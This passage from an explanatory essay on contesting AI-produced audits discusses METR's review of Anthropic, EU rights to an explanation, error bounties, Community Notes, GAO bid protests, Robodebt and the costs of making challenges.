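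METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which someone who saw only the totals could hardly have noticed. METR had received non-public material from Anthropic for this review and also used some from an earlier one. So a critic who has only a summary can challenge the reasoning and the method, but usually has to take the numbers on trust.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company might not disclose such automation, but the tests are stronger. The challenge therefore upheld Anthropic's conclusion but not its explanation. A public record of challenges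 should list these outcomes separately, because an auditor that is often right for bad reasons will eventually reach a wrong conclusion.

METR handled the correction well. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipates Anthropic's changes, listed the differences, and recommended that people read the original. But Anthropic decided what to share, and METR could publish its objections but couldn't make the company revise anything. Brundage and colleagues expect even mature audits of AI companies to give the public summarised or redacted versions, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators see the full report. The public would then depend on others to make any challenge that requires the evidence.

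### Legal rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice considered this right in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her unable to afford it.

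The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her right against the company's interest.

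An explanation of this kind is more useful for a challenge than the fluent reasons a language model writes after its verdict. A person who learns that a different address would have changed the result has something specific to dispute. But the explanation does not show her whether the company's threshold was fair, or whether the system makes many mistakes about people in her position.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone and that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A regulation that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027,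 as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether its date moved too. Counting on the right before December 2027 would be unwise.

Neither law does much for the parties to a typical public audit. The GDPR protects living people, not companies, so it would not have helped most of the VA's suppliers even if they had been European. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention audits of contracts or budgets. An audit that led an office to stop someone's benefits could fall under both laws, because it would end in a decision about a person.

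A citizen who only reads an audit has no right to an explanation under either law, but she has some weaker rights. The AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exception probably covers most newspapers. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. She may also be able to get the records behind a government audit through freedom-of-information laws, though these generally cover only existing documents, so officials don't have to write an explanation.

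In the United States, due process protects people against the government, not against private companies, and only if they stand to lose something the law protects. Katyal worries that this leaves a gap when governments hand decisions to contractors with secret software, because people may never discover that a biased system was used to judge them.

### Paying for errors, and letting readers annotate

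A publisher can create a right to object where the law gives none, for instance by offering an error bounty, which pays anyone who finds a mistake. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays reviewers to search published research papers for errors, with larger bonuses for more serious ones. A similar bounty could cover an AI-produced audit.

A checker has a reason to take part if the bounty, multiplied by the chance of finding an error, exceeds the cost of checking a claim. At five minutes per claim and $20 an hour, each check costs $1.67. The bounty therefore has to be at least $33 per error if 10 of an audit's 200 claims are false, and at least $333 if only one is. Either way, the publisher pays about $333, the cost of checking all 200 claims once. A bounty is no cheaper than hiring a checker, but it lets outsiders decide where to look, and the publisher cannot choose a friendly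 checker. Bounties could also cover important omissions, which a checker who verifies only the published claims would never find.

AI has made it much easier to submit false reports of errors. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty for security flaws after AI-written reports of non-existent flaws overwhelmed them. An audit bounty could require each report to quote the claim and the passage that contradicts it, so software could reject invented quotations before a person reviewed them.

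Public annotation lets readers attach notes to individual claims. The best-known system is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. Simply counting votes would favour the larger political camp, so X fits each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note in general. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the main political divide, so their product measures approval that comes only from being on the same side. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if *i*ₙ reaches 0.4. If only the governor's opponents like a note on his savings claim, the last term accounts for most of their approval, and the note stays hidden. If his supporters also rate it helpful,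 *i*ₙ rises.

This would suit audits of politicians, because it rewards notes that people on both sides accept. But agreement across political camps doesn't prove that a note is true, and a claim about ceiling lifts on page 61 may never get enough ratings. Speed is another problem. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing the notes had not clearly reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes arrived after most people had seen the posts. An audit stays relevant for longer than a post, so delays should matter less for audits.

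### Appeals to somebody independent

A bounty or a note can expose an error, but somebody still has to rule on it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit body that works for Congress rather than the agencies, offers a useful model. A company that thinks an agency wrongly rejected its bid for a contract can protest to the GAO, which has 100 days to decide. The company's lawyers can read confidential documents, including a rival's bid, if they promise not to show them to their client. This solves much of the problem of getting access to secret evidence.

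In the 2024 fiscal year the GAO upheld 16 per cent of the protests it decided on the merits, yet 52 per cent of protesters got some form of relief, mostly because the agency corrected its own decision after the protest. Having to answer an independent body seems to produce more corrections than the rulings do. These are disputes over contract awards, where both sides have lawyers, so the percentages are not evidence about AI audits. But the deadline, the restricted access and the published statistics would be easy to adopt for them.

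For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modeled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would find patterns across many audits that no single complaint reveals. But it would not necessarily rule on an individual supplier's case, so suppliers would still need an appeal procedure.

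### Who can afford to object

The most serious objection to relying on challenges is that they favour people with time and money. The deputies that Operação Serenata de Amor flagged had staff and a public platform and could safely ignore the accusation, but a family cannot ignore the loss of a benefit.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, everyone could object to a debt in principle, but many people paid debts they did not owe. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded repayment if their benefits looked too high for that average income. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without a job, appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight while unemployed. The government expected people to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. It claimed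 about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million before it had to refund the money.

Much of the damage came from making people disprove debts. If the agency has to produce evidence of a debt before it demands repayment, people won't end up owing money just because they never replied. The agency should also continue payments while a challenge is pending. This costs money when the finding is right, and some people will object only to gain time, so the agency and the person challenging it must both meet deadlines.

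The auditor should also apply a successful challenge to every similar case. Suppose 1,000 of the city's false flags come from one fault, such as treating instalments as duplicate payments. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 99.996 per cent. If the auditor has to find the cause and rerun all the affected items, one objection clears the other 999 recipients too, including those who never opened the letter. If it corrects only the records of those who object, it may clear about ten people. Rerunning all the affected items is easier with software than with human auditors, whose mistakes are less uniform.

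Wealthy parties can also misuse the procedure by contesting every line until the auditor gives up. An auditor can limit this by publishing the finding and the reply side by side once the deadline has passed, even if the dispute continues. Chatbots may help smaller parties write competent replies, but they will also help large contractors write replies in bulk.

Successfully challenging a false flag still takes an afternoon. The city could pay $50 to each person who does so, which in the example would cost about $113,000 a year for some 2,270 overturned flags. The auditor would then have a reason to make the system flag fewer payments. A setting that caught only 70 per cent of irregular payments but wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of proper ones would produce 350 true flags and about 300 false ones. It would also miss 100 more irregular payments, and whether that is worthwhile depends on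 how large they are.
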